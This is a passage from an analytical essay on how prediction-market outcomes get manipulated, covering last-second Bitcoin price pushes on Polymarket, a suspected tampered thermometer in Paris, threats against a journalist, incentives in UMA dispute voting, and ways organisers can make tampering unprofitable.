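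Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profits of each of the 243,155 wallets (accounts) that traded the five-minute bet. They classified a wallet as a manipulator's if it had taken part in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 from them in total. The 821 wallets that met both conditions gained $8.2 million in those rounds and roughly broke even in the others. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated rounds, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

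This method's weakness is that it selects wallets by their profits. Anyone who searches 243,155 wallets for winners will find some who were only lucky. The group broke even in other rounds, but that doesn't rule out luck, because lucky traders would also have had no advantage there. Everyone else's losses are partly a product of the same selection, since one trader's gain is another's loss and removing the winners leaves mostly losers. The $8.2 million is best read as these wallets' winnings rather than the amount stolen through manipulation. Market makers lost an average of $381 in each of these rounds, whereas they earned $215 in a normal one, which is a somewhat cleaner sign that these rounds were unusual.

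In August 2026 Polymarket stopped settling the bet on the price at a single instant and soon began using the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the final figure by only a sixth as much. The 921 wallets identified by the same method had made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds in the 79 days before the switch, but made $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards.

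Some of that fall was to be expected, because wallets chosen for an unusually good period tend to do worse in the next one. One could find out how much by choosing wallets on their results in the first half of the earlier period and checking how much they made in the second half, before the rule changed. Bloomberg's July report on the study may also have scared some manipulators away.

Two other changes don't depend on how the wallets were chosen. The late surge and the reversal largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes against favourites succeeded no more often than expected from normal results. This is good evidence that the old rule caused the late trading. It doesn't fully distinguish manipulators from market makers protecting themselves, though, because market makers also have less to offset in the last seconds, when most of the average is already fixed.

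The length of the bet also mattered. Polymarket's fifteen-minute bet used the same single-instant rule and was popular before the five-minute bet existed, but the late surge when it settled was only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. The price usually moves further from its starting point over fifteen minutes than over five, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result.

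### A thermometer in Paris

The Bitcoin traders moved a real price, which Chainlink reported correctly, but in April 2026 someone may have changed a measurement. Polymarket was settling bets on Paris's highest temperature with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the station's temperature reading reached 18.8°C on the afternoon of 15 April, then started to fall. That evening it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Τα Νέα's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded either jump.

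People bet about $1.4 million on the temperatures for those two days, more than twice as much per day as usual. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one bet won about $14,000 on the first day. Alo!'s *Kladio se u vremensku prognozu pa uzeo 18.000 evra! Nadležni hitno reagovali!*, which relays a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes an anonymous user who staked $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398. After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system.

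The readings, the winning bets and the complaint are well documented. In late April, however, people only suspected that someone had heated the sensor, and nobody had shown that the winners were involved. Kennedy and colleagues wrote that the cause was unconfirmed. The popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer began as speculation among weather enthusiasts, and El País' *Una subida de temperatura de hasta 35.000 dólares* (2026) describes videos of a man with a hairdryer as unverified. The sensor may have malfunctioned, but the vice-president of Infoclimat, the weather association that reported the anomalies, told journalists that two accidental faults in such a short time would be rare. Both faults would also have had to coincide with unusually heavy betting.

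Tampering would have been easy. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that the station stood beside a public road, behind a metre-high fence, without camera surveillance. Τα Νέα gives the maximum penalty for this offence as seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. But a severe penalty deters people only if they expect to get caught, and bettors can be hard to identify. Polymarket didn't reverse the payouts. On 19 April it switched to a thermometer at Le Bourget airport, so the bets still depended on a single station.

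### A journalist who wouldn't change his report

A resolution source can also be a person. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh, injuring nobody. According to Common Dreams' *'Bone-Chilling': Gamblers 'Vowing to Kill' Journalist Unless He Changes Iran War Report* (2026), people had wagered more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The rules excluded intercepted missiles, so people who had bet on "no" could win only if the object that landed was a fragment of an interceptor.

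Fabian received a series of messages, polite at first, asking him to correct his report. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) quotes Fabian's account, in which one sender later threatened to spend at least $900,000 to "finish" him because he was about to make the senders lose that sum. Somebody circulated a forged message in which Fabian agreed to change the story. Another bettor asked a journalist Fabian knew to persuade him, and offered a share of the winnings. Fabian left his report unchanged and went to the police.

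Most of these details come from Fabian, but *The Washington Post* reviewed at least one of the threatening messages, according to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike* (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved. It is less certain who sent the messages or whether any of the senders stood to lose $900,000. It is also unclear whether a correction would have changed the result, because other people had footage of the explosion.

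If the figure was true, though, a correction that raised the chance of a "no" by only ten percentage points would have been worth $90,000 to the bettor, and he could have offered that money as a bribe. Fabian worried that another journalist might accept such an offer. That journalist wouldn't need to invent anything, because the first reports of a missile strike are often uncertain and he could choose the more profitable version.

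### Judges who vote with the majority

Changing the report would not have guaranteed a win, because people can dispute a result on Polymarket. UMA, an outside service that settles such disputes, had not yet made a final ruling on the missile bet when Protos published *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*.

To settle a question through UMA, somebody proposes an answer and puts up money as a bond. If nobody challenges the answer, it stands. If somebody does, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on it, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's tokens. UMA fines those who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct outcome.

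The fine gives a voter a reason to agree with the others, whether or not they are right. Suppose a voter is sure that the correct answer is "no" but thinks there is a 70% chance that most tokens will be cast for "yes". If the fine is $100, she expects to lose $70 by voting "no" and only $30 by voting "yes". If everybody expects the others to vote for the same answer, she does best to vote for it too, whether it is true or false. The truth has an advantage when it is obvious, because each voter can guess that the others will see it. If the rules are ambiguous, voters may look to whatever the largest token holders seem to favour.

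The fine is also a poor deterrent for somebody who wants a false ruling, because she pays it only if she fails. If she persuades or outvotes the others, she is in the majority, and the honest voters pay it instead.

In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal compared the previous year's UMA votes with Polymarket accounts. The newspaper directly linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half of the votes.

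A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its bets lead to UMA votes, and that UMA spreads the authority to settle disputes instead of giving it to one decision maker. One voter, who goes by Scout, admitted that he regularly bet on disputes while voting on them. He argued that people with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while he had a reason to research it properly.

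Scout is right that research takes effort and that somebody has to reward it. But his bet rewards him for winning the vote, and good research helps him win only if the other voters follow the evidence. The newspaper's figures show that many voters had a motive to vote for the wrong side, but they don't show that those voters did so. A voter with few tokens could not have changed many results. The concentration of votes is more worrying, because a false ruling may need the agreement of only a few people.

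In some disputes, the ruling itself looks wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bet, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. Somebody proposed "yes" when no qualifying agreement existed, and after a challenge, UMA's vote upheld that answer. UMA's voting system has no independent check on the result, although The Wall Street Journal reports that Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions.

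### When the author settles the question

Play-money sites remove most of the financial motive for tampering, but some give one person complete control over how a question is settled. On Manifold, for example, users write their own questions and normally settle them too. An author who also bets on her question, or forecasts it for her record, has a stake in the answer she chooses. She risks only the anger of other users if she settles it dishonestly.

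She can improve her score without lying about clear outcomes. Suppose she writes 20 questions, forecasts 70% on each, and finds that four of them are ambiguous. An impartial judge would rule that the event happened in only two of those four. If she rules in her own favour on all four, two penalties fall from 0.49 to 0.09, and her average Brier score improves by 0.04. That is twice the margin MacKay thought a convincing tournament win required. She may even believe she is being fair, because she wrote the questions and can tell herself what she meant.

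A site with thousands of small questions about people's own lives or work has good reason to let authors settle them, since the author may be the only person who knows or cares what happened. Other users can avoid authors with a reputation for unfair rulings. This protects them better against someone who writes hundreds of questions than against someone who waits to rule unfairly on a single important one.

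### Making tampering unprofitable

The condition at the start of this section suggests that an organiser can deter tampering by reducing the stake, making the result harder to change, or increasing the cost and expected penalty of tampering.

Averaging reduces the effect of a brief change. It worked well for the Bitcoin bet and would also help with thermometers. A 5°C spike lasting 12 minutes can raise the day's highest reading by several degrees, but it changes the day's average by only about 0.04°C. Averaging doesn't help when people want to know the highest temperature, or when a question, such as whether a missile landed, has no series of readings to average.

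When several sources settle a question, a tamperer has to change more than one of them. If the organiser takes the middle reading from three weather stations, heating one thermometer has very little effect. But the sources must be independent, because ten newspapers that repeat one journalist's report give no more protection than that report alone. The Bitcoin bet used prices from many exchanges, but traders who profit from price differences kept those prices close together, so moving the price on the largest exchange could also move the combined figure.

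An organiser can easily bar judges with a stake in the outcome if it knows who they are. A forecasting site can forbid authors to forecast the questions they settle, or have its own staff settle them, as Good Judgment Open does. Among anonymous token holders, a ban would mainly affect the honest ones, because others could bet from one wallet and judge from another. The organiser would also have to pay for the research that people like Scout now do in the hope of winning their bets.

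Liu and colleagues propose a system that lets people with a stake in the outcome vote but makes a false ruling too expensive. Voters must put up money before they vote, and anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond to send it to a more trusted reviewer. The reviewer can take the money of those who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate the bettors. The system accepts a dispute only if the money needed to control the vote is at least as large as the possible gain from a false ruling. If a false ruling could earn $1 million and a majority decides, voters must put up a total of at least $2 million.

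In simulations with past data from Polymarket and UMA, the system could settle 99% of the disputes it accepted by paying voters about $120 or less per dispute, assuming they had to do a moderate amount of work. But it depends on the reviewer, who becomes the new target for bribes and threats. It also has to estimate the possible gain from tampering using only the bets it can see, so it could underestimate the gain for someone with a second bet on another site or a reputation that depends on the answer.

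A cap on bets directly reduces what a bettor can gain by tampering. In the Paris example, limiting the payout to $1,000 would lower the gain from heating the thermometer from about $19,300 to $894. That is still much more than the $50 cost, so the cap should be combined with a fence, a camera or a realistic chance of punishment. Bettors can also get around a cap by opening several accounts, unless the site checks identities.

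The remaining option is to refuse questions that are too easy to manipulate. Dai and colleagues point out that American law already limits regulated exchanges to contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A simple test is to compare the money bet on a question with the cost of changing its answer. A question about a national election passes easily, but one that depends on a single unguarded thermometer fails once people bet more than trivial sums on it. An exchange that earns fees from popular bets has a reason to apply the test leniently.

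### Tampering for reputation alone

Nearly all of this evidence comes from bets for money, and there is little direct evidence that forecasters tamper with outcomes to protect their records. The same condition applies to these forecasters, but its terms have different values.

A forecaster usually has much less to gain from tampering than a bettor does. If she has given an event a 70% chance, making it happen improves her Brier score on that question by 0.40, which changes her average over 100 questions by only 0.004. A bettor who discovers an unguarded sensor can buy as many shares as the market will sell him, but a forecaster can't give one question extra weight in her record. She also has more to lose, because her reputation is attached to her name and a scandal could destroy it. Volunteers on a forecasting site are therefore unlikely to tamper with sensors to improve their place on a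 leaderboard.

A forecaster has a large stake in how a question is settled when a small improvement in her record would bring a large reward. If she is just below the cut-off for a paid job, or just short of the record that would let her act without supervision, she may gain as much from one favourable ruling as a bettor gains from a successful long shot. The same is true of a commentator famous for a single prediction.

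Changing an event is usually too hard to be worthwhile for someone who has only her reputation to gain, unless she already controls it, as the builder does. Changing a measurement is easy for the person who takes it. When no money is at stake, tampering is most likely in disputes over rulings, because arguing for a favourable reading of the rules takes little effort and is often legitimate. Fines and cameras can't prevent that, but an organiser can have people who don't know the forecasts settle the unclear cases.

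Tampering is harder to detect when the motive is reputation rather than money. Dai and colleagues could trace suspicious profits through a public record of every trade, and weather enthusiasts knew that somebody had an interest in the Paris readings because they could see the bets. A forecaster who quietly persuades an official or a moderator leaves no such record. An organiser can still check whether question authors settle their own questions in line with their forecasts more often than independent judges settle similar ones. If they do, some of them are probably settling questions to suit their forecasts.
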